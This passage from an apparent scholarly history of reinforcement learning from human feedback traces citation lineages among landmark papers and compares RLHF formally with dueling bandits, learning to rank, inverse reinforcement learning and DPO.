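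Work on language and music had supplied part of the method, so the change was more than a change of audience. Ziegler and colleagues took the comparisons from the 2017 paper and the KL penalty from Jaques and co-authors. Jaques and co-authors had applied RL to music, with rewards based on music theory, and later to dialogue, using people's implicit preferences. A history that covers only robots and Atari games includes the origin of the reward model but leaves out the origin of the penalty.

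Their citations also show that OpenAI was less alone in training language systems on human judgments than it appears in Lambert's second era. Julia Kreutzer and co-authors used human evaluations as rewards for machine translation in 2018. In 2019, Florian Böhm and co-authors learned a reward function from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries and trained a summarizer on it. Ziegler and colleagues call this concurrent work. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they followed both Böhm's paper and Ziegler's. OpenAI can still claim to have used larger pretrained models and a wider range of tasks than the other groups.

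The account of the method's origins changed again in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their "reward modeling approach was developed in prior work on learning to rank." They cite a 2011 book on the subject, two papers from 1989 and 1994 that used explicit feedback to improve search results, and two by Joachims and co-authors that used clicks. In the next sentence, they call the 2017 and 2018 papers on Atari and robots "a related line of research".

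Read alone, the passage suggests that RLHF came from search engines and that the Atari agents were a related line of work. But Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, led the team that wrote it, so it makes more sense as a claim about one component. People who work on search had been fitting scores to preferences for decades. Using the scores as a reward for RL is a separate step, for which Stiennon and colleagues cite Böhm and Ziegler, who had followed the 2017 paper.

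Ouyang and colleagues give the version that later histories resemble most, with events in the same order as in the usual history. They write that RLHF was "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", citing only Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues. They say it was then "recently" applied to summarizing text, and they present their own work as applying it to instructions.

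Christiano and Leike helped write this sentence five years after they helped write that the basic approach had been considered before. The passage doesn't limit RLHF to the version with deep networks, which nobody had built before 2017. With that limit, the sentence would be defensible. As written, "originally developed" makes the work sound like an invention, though they and their coauthors had presented it as scaling up.

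The rest of the passage comes almost unchanged from the 2020 paper. Stiennon and colleagues listed nine works on human feedback as a reward in six areas: dialogue, translation, semantic parsing (turning sentences into a formal representation), story generation, review generation and evidence extraction. Ouyang and colleagues cite the same works for the same areas in the same order. But while the 2020 paper presented them as uses of the idea in other domains, Ouyang and colleagues write in 2022 that the summarization research was "in turn influenced by" them, a stronger claim for which they offer no new evidence. They also omit the remark about search ranking that directly followed the list in 2020.

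At least one of the copied descriptions is doubtful. Both groups present a paper by Woon Sang Cho and co-authors as using human feedback to generate reviews, but in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had described Cho's work as learning a model of coherence from existing text. People presumably wrote that text, but writing is different from judging what a system produces, so probably not all nine works are early examples of learning from human feedback.

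Bai and colleagues mostly compare their work with that of their contemporaries. They find "particular similarity" between their assistant and two others, InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA. LaMDA was trained on absolute ratings with supervised learning, not RL, so it resembled their assistant more in purpose than in technique. They follow Stiennon and colleagues for the RL itself. They cite that paper and the 2019 one, but not the 2017 paper, which two of them, Amodei and Tom Brown, helped write.

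### Debts that a reference list can miss

Amodei and Brown knew about their own paper, and each of the five later papers has at least two of the six 2017 authors. Those six had read Akrour, Wilson and Knox closely enough to explain how their own system differed. When the names disappear in 2019, the most likely reasons are space and relevance.

The papers also had different purposes. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues presented a new solution to a problem that others had worked on for years, so they had to compare it with earlier solutions. Ouyang and colleagues cover the earlier history of RLHF in a few sentences, in a section that also discusses instruction following, the harms of language models and ways to reduce them. Their reference list is twice as long as the 2017 one, but most of it concerns other subjects.

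Each group's account of whose work it followed is a better guide than its reference list. Bai and colleagues say they follow Stiennon's approach, and Stiennon and colleagues say they follow Ziegler's. Ziegler and colleagues follow the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues in how they ask for judgments, and Christiano and colleagues follow Akrour. These acknowledgments form an unbroken chain from the 2022 paper on Anthropic's assistant back to 2012, although that paper's reference list contains nothing older than 2014. Only Stiennon and colleagues say they drew on search ranking, and nobody in the six papers says they drew on TAMER.

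Technical details sometimes confirm that a paper followed earlier work rather than acknowledging it as a courtesy. Bai and colleagues use the preference model's score directly as the reward, though they write that "There is no good reason to use this preference model score directly". They did so for simplicity, following earlier work such as Stiennon's. They also kept the KL penalty, at a strength of 0.001, though they suspected it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". When researchers keep a part they doubt because their predecessors used it, the influence is hard to dispute. Citation counts alone would not reveal either choice.

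Researchers kept using the Bradley–Terry formula after they stopped citing its source. The 2017 and 2018 papers both cite the original 1952 article, but none of the four language-model papers does, even though Stiennon and colleagues train their reward model on the formula, Bai and colleagues print it, and Ziegler and colleagues use a version for four options. The formula had become standard. Akrour's idea of learning a reward from comparisons and then training on it may also have influenced papers that don't cite it, but this is harder to prove. Anyone can recognize an equation on the page, whereas a later group could have picked up a general plan by several routes or thought of it independently.

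Citations can also overstate influence, since a paper cited in a string of ten may have had no effect on the work. Acknowledgments sometimes provide evidence of contact between researchers. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who had co-written one of the ten cited works on ratings and rankings, read drafts of the 2017 paper, and Ibarz and colleagues thank them too. A lineage needs this kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that their research changed the method, and the 2017 paper doesn't discuss their work individually.

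### How quickly researchers stop citing old work

The ancestors may also be missing because the whole field was citing less old work. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) examined about 71,500 papers on language processing. Some 62% of the works these papers cite had appeared in the previous five years. The share of references at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014 and fell to about 17.5% in 2021, the lowest on record. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to deep neural networks, and later to transformers, the network design behind today's language models.

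Part of that fall is due to longer reference lists, since the average paper had about 42% more references in 2021 than in 2014, according to Singh and colleagues. A paper with 100 references in 2014 would have cited about 30 old works. Its 2021 equivalent would have had 142 references, about 25 of them (17.5%) old. The number of old works cited therefore fell by about a sixth, while their share fell by more than 40%.

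Other studies also find that references have become more recent, but they differ widely on the size of the change. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, studied about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. In the AI subfields, the average age of a reference fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, studied about 240 million papers in 20 fields and found smaller declines from earlier peaks, of 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning.

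They also interpret the decline differently. Nguyen and Eger think it simply reflects fields where new knowledge arrives ever faster. Wahle and colleagues find that growth in the number of publications does not directly explain it. Both could be right, because a field can replace its methods quickly without publishing many more papers. Neither finding shows that researchers have forgotten anything they needed. Singh and colleagues say nobody can measure "citational amnesia" directly, because an expert would have to decide which old papers were good, relevant and missing.

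Counting the old references in the six landmark papers in the same way gives an uneven result.

| Paper | References | At least ten years old | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 45 | 6 (13%) | 1952 |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | 57 | 8 (14%) | 1952 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 2008 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 73 | 9 (12%) | 1932 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 91 | 0 | 2013 |
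| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | About 60 | 0 | 2014 |

All six are below the 17.5% that Singh and colleagues found for language processing in 2021, and three are at or near zero. Six papers are too few to establish a trend, and the general decline can't explain the pattern anyway. In Singh's data, citations to a typical paper peak a year after publication and then halve about every four years. At that rate, works on preference-based RL from 2011 would still have received about 70% as many citations in 2019 as in 2017, and about 42% as many in 2022. The landmark papers stopped citing preference-based RL from before 2017 within two years.

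The 2020 paper is the strongest evidence against the idea that researchers simply forgot earlier work. Its nine old references include four on search, one of them from 1989, and the oldest is Rensis Likert's 1932 article on measuring attitudes. Stiennon and colleagues went back decades for work relevant to ranking texts and questioning people, but they did not cite TAMER or Akrour's papers, which were about ten years old at most. Age therefore mattered less than subject: once the task was text, the researchers turned to earlier work on text and cited only two papers from the literature on robots and games, both by their own colleagues.

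These choices affect what later readers learn about the field's history. Singh and colleagues found that the most cited language-processing papers of the last decade had references covering the narrowest range of years, which was not true in the 1990s. Someone who learns about RLHF from the InstructGPT paper and looks up its references will find no work on training agents from human feedback older than 2017. They would have to read the related-work section of the 2017 paper to learn that the idea is older.

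## Formal comparison with bandits and search ranking

None of the six landmark papers cites bandit theory, but Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training setup as a "bandit environment" that presents a prompt, takes one response, scores it and ends the episode. By that description, RLHF for single answers belongs to a family of problems that researchers in web search and machine translation had studied for years.

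### One prompt, one answer, one score

Bandit problems are named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who pulls one lever never learns what the other machines would have paid. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, the context, before each choice. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) treats translation as an extension of this problem. The system receives a source sentence and produces one translation, which a person rates. It never sees a correct translation, or a rating for any translation it did not produce. Replacing the sentence with a prompt and the translation with an answer gives RLHF for single answers.

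The unusual feature is the number of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible 20-word sentences, and the system tries one of them.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe the same process one word at a time, as ordinary RL. Each word is then an action, and the reward arrives only after the last one. The two descriptions agree because nothing outside the system intervenes between words, and because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its words:

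log P(answer) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(last word)

Training that raises the left side in proportion to the answer's score therefore raises every term on the right in the same proportion. Researchers can use whichever description suits their algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues chose the word-by-word description because it let them train a second network to predict the final score from a partial translation, which makes learning steadier.

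The robots and Atari games of 2017 don't fit the bandit description, because a move in Pong changes what happens next. Formally, the step from games to language removed these delayed consequences and made the set of actions enormous. The usual history instead presents that step as a move to harder tasks.

Those consequences matter again when an answer affects what follows. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight but gives no date. Guessing a date earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the conversation. Asking for the date earns 0.2, but the user's reply allows a booking that earns 0.9. A learner that treats each turn as a separate bandit problem compares 0.5 with 0.2 and never asks. RL over the whole conversation compares 0.5 with the total of 1.1 and favors asking. Tool use has the same structure, since a model's search query determines which pages it reads next. The bandit description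 still fits a long conversation if people judge only the next reply and the episode ends there, because everything said earlier is then part of the context.

### From clicks to duels

Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) proposed learning from clicks because users rarely agree to give explicit feedback. A click is a poor absolute rating of a result's quality. On one university search engine, the average position of the links people clicked was between 6.0 and 6.3 for each of three ranking methods, although people judged the methods to differ substantially in quality. Users clicked on the most promising links they saw, however good or bad the whole list was.

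Joachims therefore turned clicks into comparisons. In one example, a user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked the first, third and seventh links. If the user read from the top, they passed over the second link before choosing the third, so they probably preferred the third. They probably also preferred the seventh link to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The three clicks therefore give five comparisons. None involves the links below the seventh, which the user may never have seen. In *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search*, Joachims described an eye-tracking study that supported this interpretation of clicks. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) extended it to people who reword a search several times.

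The training method, Ranking SVM, gives every document a score and tries to place the preferred document at least one point above the other. The penalty is 0 if the preferred document is one point above and 2 if it is one point below, compared with 0.31 and 1.31 under Bradley–Terry. Both methods use only the difference between two scores, so the function Joachims trained was effectively a reward model. After training on a couple of hundred examples, it ranked results better than Google for a particular group of users. This supports Stiennon and colleagues' remark that their reward modeling came from learning to rank.

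A search engine scores and sorts documents that already exist, so Ranking SVM did not need a policy to generate text. A language model has 10^94 possible answers, too many to score individually, so RLHF uses RL to find high-scoring ones.

Click logs are also limited to what the old system showed. A good page in position 10,000 gets no clicks, so the search engine has to show it to someone to find out that it is good. This is called exploration, and some of the results tried this way will be bad. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) counts these bad choices against the learner. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two of K options in each round and sees only which one wins. For a search engine, the options are ranking methods. The engine mixes the results of two methods into one list and checks which method's links get more clicks.

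If the best option beats another with probability 1/2 + ε, then ε measures how much worse the other one is. Yue and colleagues define two kinds of regret, the total cost of not having shown the best option from the start:

strong regret = sum over all rounds of (ε for the first option shown + ε for the second)

weak regret = sum over all rounds of the smaller of the two

Suppose the best method beats X with 60% of users and Y with 70%. A duel between X and Y adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to strong regret and 0.1 to weak regret. A duel between the best method and Y adds 0.2 to strong regret and nothing to weak regret. Pairing the best method with itself adds no regret of either kind, but it gives the learner no information.

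Yue and colleagues' algorithm keeps one candidate and compares it with all the others in turn. It drops options that clearly lose and replaces the candidate when another option clearly wins. Its expected regret is of order (K/ε) × log T, where T is the number of rounds and ε is the gap between the two best options, and they proved that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Regret grows as ε shrinks because closer contests take many more duels to settle, which outweighs the smaller loss to the user in each duel. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 1/0.1² = 100 duels with a regret of 0.1 each, or 10 in total. A 51–49 preference takes about 10,000 duels with a regret of 0.01 each, or 100 in total.

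*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) describes a search engine that continuously adjusts its ranking formula. It tries a small random change on the next query, and if the changed version wins a duel against the current one, the formula moves slightly in that direction. Average regret falls with the fourth root of the number of queries, so halving it takes 16 times as many queries. Yue and Joachims tested the method on real web searches, but with simulated users.

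RLHF developers could mostly ignore regret because they paid labelers to read bad answers. In dueling-bandit terms, they explored first and released a model afterwards. An assistant that shows its own users two answers and asks which is better has the same problem as a search engine, since every poor answer goes to someone who wanted a good one. A history that runs from Atari to ChatGPT leaves out this regret.

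### When preferences go in a circle

Yue and colleagues assumed that the options have a consistent order from best to worst, and named the Bradley–Terry model as one that meets their conditions. The original dueling bandit therefore handles circular preferences no better than a reward model does, but later researchers dropped the assumption of a consistent order.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. As in the earlier example with three labelers, the best Bradley–Terry fit is a tie, at 50% for every pair, provided labelers compare each pair equally often. The average penalty, calculated as for any reward model, is 0.693 per comparison, while a model that used the true percentages would get 0.673. Developers would find the error hard to notice because the 0.02 difference looks like ordinary disagreement between labelers.

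The equal scores also depend on equal numbers of comparisons. Suppose the labelers compared A with B 300 times and each of the other pairs 100 times. The best-fitting scores would be about 0.11 for A, 0 for C and −0.11 for B. The reward model would then predict that people prefer A to C and C to B, when they actually prefer C to A and B to C. A would score highest because the labelers compared it with B more often, even though people's preferences had not changed.

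*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed a different goal for such cases. Its von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any single option. Here the mixture is one third each of A, B and C. Against a rival that always gives A, it wins 50% of the time when it gives A, 40% when it gives B and 60% when it gives C, which averages 50%. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists.

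Equal reward scores do not produce this mixture. If the original language model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, RL with equal rewards and a KL penalty leaves those proportions unchanged. A rival that always gives C would then win 0.8 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% + 0.1 × 50% = 57% of the time.

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* defines the winner differently, as the option that beats the most others, and presents algorithms for finding it. Dudík and colleagues object that duplicates can change the result. The table shows the effect on the three answers of adding a paraphrase of A that people like exactly as much as A, assuming labelers compare every pair equally often.

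| Rule | A, B and C | With a paraphrase of A added |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner (beats every other option) | None | None |
| Copeland winner (beats the most options) | Three-way tie | C |
| Highest Bradley–Terry score | Three-way tie | C |
| Von Neumann winner | One third each | B and C one third each; A and its paraphrase share the rest |

C wins only because it now beats the same answer twice. The objection applies more strongly to language models than to search engines, because a search engine may have a few duplicate ranking methods, but a language model can paraphrase any answer endlessly.

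The evidence that cycles are common comes from search. Dudík and colleagues drew sets of ranking methods from a collection of 136 and simulated users' clicks. As the sets grew, the chance that one method beat all the others dropped quickly. But in more than a million cases, the mixture that formed the von Neumann winner never contained more than five methods, and most contained one or three. Because the clicks were simulated, the experiment can't show how often people's preferences between written answers form cycles.

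A mixture may also be the wrong remedy. If the cycle comes from three people who each have a consistent favorite, an assistant that can identify the user can give each person their own favorite, which is better for all of them than a random choice. The contextual dueling bandit allows for this because the context can include information about the user. RLHF usually pools the labelers' comparisons and discards information about who made each one. The game-theoretic goal returned in 2023, when Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains language models toward a policy that no other policy beats on average.

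### Ratings from translators' readers and map users

Bandit researchers working on language were using the full name of RLHF, if not the abbreviation, before the assistants that made it famous. Kaufmann and colleagues trace "RLHF" to papers from 2021 and 2022, but Nguyen and colleagues called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback" in July 2017. The phrase is also in the title of *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020).

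Nguyen and colleagues simulated human ratings by distorting BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a reference, to make it coarse, inconsistent, and sometimes too harsh or too generous. They based the amount of inconsistency on 7,200 sentences that several people had rated. Their systems learned first from ordinary translated text, then from one simulated rating per sentence. With undistorted ratings, the average score rose by 2.8 points for German-to-English translation and 1.1 for Chinese-to-English. On new sentences, scored somewhat differently, the gains were 1.8 and 0.9. Ratings as inconsistent as real people's cut the improvement by about 30%, while simple good-or-bad ratings still raised the score by at least a point.

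In an earlier project on an e-commerce site, a translation system failed to improve after customers gave 148,000 star ratings to translated product titles. The same methods worked with simulated ratings, so Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, blamed the quality of the customers' ratings and set out to collect better ones. Sixteen students rated 800 translations of TED talks from 1 to 5, and 14 students compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correcting for each person's habit of giving high or low marks raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28.

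Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and used each to train a translation system by RL. The system started at 27.0 BLEU and reached 28.1 with ratings and 27.8 with comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had found comparisons much easier for people to make consistently, but comparisons had no clear advantage for translation. Part of the gap may be because 800 translations yield 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. The human contribution is also hard to isolate, because Kreutzer and colleagues drew about 80% of the reward models' training examples from other translations with automatic scores to keep the models from memorizing the small set of human judgments.

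Kreutzer and colleagues followed the same steps as the 2019 recipe: train a text model on examples, collect human judgments, fit a reward model, then apply RL. They also limited how widely the system explored, so that its translations stayed within the range the reward model could judge, which is also the main purpose of the KL penalty. By the strictest definition used earlier, which requires comparisons, a reward model, a deep network and a language model, RLHF begins in 2019, or in May 2018 if a translation network counts as a language model. Kreutzer and colleagues did not develop their method independently, since they took their comparison formula from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

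The same month, Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, worked on questions whose answers ordinary users cannot check. Their system turned English questions about maps into database queries. Few people can read the query language, and checking an answer could mean counting the 951 hotels listed in Paris. They therefore converted each query into short statements, such as one naming the town it referred to, and asked users to mark each statement right or wrong. Nine users judged about 1,000 queries, at an average of 16 seconds per query.

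Each statement corresponded to particular parts of the query, so the whole answer was no longer a single action with a single score, and the system could learn from the correct parts of a wrong answer. It learned directly from the log, without a reward model. Its accuracy score (F1) rose from 57.5 to 58.4, compared with 57.8 when it only imitated the queries that users had marked entirely correct. With simulated feedback on all 22,765 available questions, it reached 64.4. The simulated log was both larger and free of mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the further gain came from more feedback and how much from cleaner feedback.

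These projects treated the reliability of ordinary users as a research question, which the usual history barely covers because hired labelers supplied the feedback in the landmark experiments. But Stiennon and colleagues had reported how often their labelers and researchers agreed, so the 2020 paper on offline RLHF goes too far in claiming that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences used in OpenAI's work.

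### Why bandit theory did not produce ChatGPT

Bandit theory had no workable algorithm for choosing among 10^94 answers. Yue and colleagues' regret bound grows in proportion to the number of options, so it is useless at that size. Dudík and colleagues designed methods for very large sets of policies, but the steps one of them requires grow with the eighth power of the number of actions, so doubling the actions multiplies the bound by 256. Their simplest method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other, an idea from Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, but it must track every policy separately.

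Neural networks avoid this by generalizing from one answer to similar ones, and the translation researchers relied on them too. Nguyen and colleagues used a deep RL algorithm, and their results depended heavily on earlier training. A German–English system trained only briefly on translated text gained 7.1 points from bandit feedback, far more than the fully trained system. It still finished at about 26, while the fully trained system had started at 38. Feedback improved the weak model but did not replace further training on translated text. Kreutzer and colleagues found the same limit. Human ratings added 1.1 BLEU points, while training on reference translations of TED talks could add about 7.

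So deep RL and pretrained models are the more plausible explanation for why RLHF succeeded when it did, and a history of that success can leave out regret bounds and von Neumann winners. There is less reason to leave out the translation experiments. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both cite them, and Kreutzer and colleagues had combined human judgments, a learned reward and a text-generating network more than a year before the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues.

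## Formal comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

A dueling bandit algorithm can learn which option people prefer without modeling why they prefer it. Inverse RL looks for a reward function that would explain someone's choices, and a reward model does much the same with a labeler's comparisons. The two are similar enough that the preference formula in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) follows from the model that "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2008) applied to taxi drivers' routes. Researchers still disagree about whether this similarity makes RLHF a form of inverse RL.

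### Many rewards explain the same behavior

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from behavior they assumed to be optimal and looked for the reward function it maximizes. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what a natural system is optimizing.

Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that too many reward functions fit the same behavior. Suppose a driver has three routes to work and always takes the first. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the three routes would explain this, and so would 100, 0 and 0. Even a reward of zero for every route would, because then no route is better than the first. Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a usable answer, but that answer may not match the driver's real goal.

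Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a route's miles of highway and number of left turns. A learner whose routes have the same average feature values as the expert's then earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. Matching these averages is enough to copy a skill, but many mixtures of routes have the same averages.

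Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the demonstrator always chooses the best option. They looked for the probabilities that match the observed averages while favoring no route more than the match requires. When actions have predictable results, the answer is:

probability of a route = e^(reward of the route) / (sum of e^(reward) over all possible routes)

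For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the driver takes the three routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. These choices reveal more about the rewards than those of a perfect driver, who would always take the first route. They rule out rewards of zero everywhere, which would predict equal use of all three routes, and they show that the second route is better than the third. Some ambiguity remains, since rewards of 12, 11 and 10 predict the same percentages.

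Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They learned the drivers' preferences from a fifth of the usable trips, using 22 counts of road and turn types, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predictions covered 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. Most of that gain came from learning the drivers' preferences rather than from applying the exponential rule to the whole route. An earlier kind of inverse RL model, which applied the rule at each turn, reached 77%.

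### From every route to two clips

If roadworks close the third route without changing how the driver weighs the other two, the third term drops out of the sum, and the driver takes the first route with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The same step works for any pair of behaviors and gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

Christiano and colleagues fitted this formula to comparisons, in which a person chooses between two video clips, whereas a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done.

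The smaller set of options makes the fitting far easier. Learning from a demonstration requires a sum over all possible behaviors, while a comparison needs only two terms. Ziebart and colleagues sped up the calculation by counting only "reasonably good paths", and for text the full sum would run over something like the 10^94 sentences of the bandit comparison. Where chance affects what happens, the probability of a path also depends on more than the person's choices, and Ziebart and colleagues had to approximate. Learning from comparisons avoids this problem because the labeler judges clips that have already happened.

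The derivation depends on several assumptions. The first is that adding or removing options leaves the odds between the others unchanged, which fails when options are near-duplicates. Suppose half the drivers cross a river by bridge and half by tunnel, and the city opens an identical second bridge beside the first. The formula predicts that a third will use each crossing, but the bridge users would probably split between the two bridges and the tunnel would keep its half. The assumption is harmless within a single pair of clips, but it matters to anyone who combines comparisons with demonstrations, because the sum for a demonstration includes many near-duplicates.

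The formula also treats a clip as complete in itself. A taxi route runs to its destination, while the 2017 clips lasted a second or two and usually began in different situations. A labeler may prefer a clip because the robot ends it in a good position. The reward model then counts a future benefit as a reward already earned. Christiano and colleagues recognized that the different starting points complicate the interpretation, but their system still learned well. Finally, using one reward scale for both kinds of evidence assumes that people are as careful when judging as when acting, though someone who drives badly may be an excellent judge of driving.

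The 2017 formula's likeness to inverse RL is better explained by a common source in the study of choice than by borrowing. Christiano and colleagues attribute the formula to Bradley and Terry, and describe it as a special case of a choice rule that the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard developed in the 1950s. They mention inverse RL separately, as a way to get a reward from demonstrations.

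### A game between a person and a robot

Christiano and colleagues did claim a connection to one branch of the field. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had pointed out two problems with a robot that watches people and adopts the reward it infers. First, a robot that sees people wanting coffee in the morning should want to get it for them, but one that adopts their reward would want coffee itself. Second, someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because a good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare beans are.

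"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The person knows what the reward depends on, while the robot starts with a range of possibilities. Each sees what the other does, and the robot revises its beliefs based on the person's actions. Because both gain when the robot understands the goal, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

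An example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows why acting like an expert is not the best way to teach. A person who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51 makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But the robot would take that as a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, and this gain of 4.1 outweighs the 0.02 the person gave up.

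Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals. The robot did better when the simulated person chose a path to inform the robot than when the person went straight for the highest reward. No human took part, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could be seen as an instance of this game in which the person may only state preferences. This is formally fair, but the restriction removes most of the cooperation. Their system trained its policy on the average of several reward models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that acting on the average of the possible rewards is the best a robot can do once it can learn nothing more. Before that point, a robot playing the cooperative game would also act to find out what the person wants. The nearest equivalent in the 2017 system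 was to show people the pairs of clips on which the reward models disagreed most, and in some tasks this made the results worse. The system also treated every answer as a simple report of preference, even if the labeler was trying to teach it something.

The full game probably stayed out of practical systems because solving it took too much computation. In the standard solution method, the number of actions grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed that exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and no longer had to assume a perfectly rational person. By then, the 2017 method was already learning Atari games from a few thousand comparisons.

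### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended the exponential rule to almost anything a person might do around a robot. To use the extended rule, a researcher has to state the options the person had and the robot behavior each one stands for.

| What the person does | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
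| Demonstrates the task | Every behavior the person could have shown | The behavior shown |
| Compares two behaviors | The two on display | The one picked |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Praises or punishes | Praise or punishment | What the robot did or what the person expected |

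The person is more likely to choose an option the more reward its behavior brings:

probability of an option = e^(rationality × its reward) / (sum of e^(rationality × reward) over all options)

Rationality is a number that sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake.

This scheme weakens one of the boundaries that the published histories rely on. Kaufmann and colleagues start their history in 2011 partly because people then began to give comparisons instead of numerical rewards. But Jeon and colleagues treat praise as a comparison too, between what the robot did and what the trainer expected, because experiments had shown that people's expectations affect how they praise or punish an agent. On that reading, Isbell's agent of 2001 was already receiving comparisons, although it used them as plain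 numbers. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they had to modify the original methods slightly to make praise and the off switch fit. Their 2020 scheme can show that older kinds of feedback are related, but it isn't evidence that earlier researchers saw the relation.

The common formula also lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the robot knew little about the goal, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. Ibarz and colleagues had chosen that order by hand for Atari in 2018. The language-model recipe also uses imitation first and comparisons second, but its demonstrations train the policy rather than the reward model.

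### Recovering a reward from a language model

In inverse RL the observed behavior is usually a person's. Rafailov and co-authors, who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), made a similar inference about the language model itself. RL with a KL penalty has a known best solution. In the notation used earlier, where β is the strength of the penalty:

P(answer under the best model) = P(answer under the original model) × e^(score / β) / Z

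Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. If the original model found every answer equally likely and β were 1, this would be the formula Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, rearranging it gives the score in terms of the model:

score = β × log(P under the best model / P under the original model) + β × log Z

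Calculating Z would require summing over every possible answer. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from another's. DPO therefore replaces the reward model's score used in RLHF with the first term, substituting the model in training for the best model. It then trains the language model directly on people's comparisons.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example of what this recovers. A firm decides whether to keep or replace an engine, and β is 0.5.

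| Engine | Choice | True reward | Original probability | Best probability | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | Keep | 1.0 | 60% | 96.8% | 0.24 |
| Low mileage | Replace | −0.5 | 40% | 3.2% | −1.26 |
| High mileage | Keep | 0.2 | 40% | 73.0% | 0.30 |
| High mileage | Replace | −0.5 | 60% | 27.0% | −0.40 |

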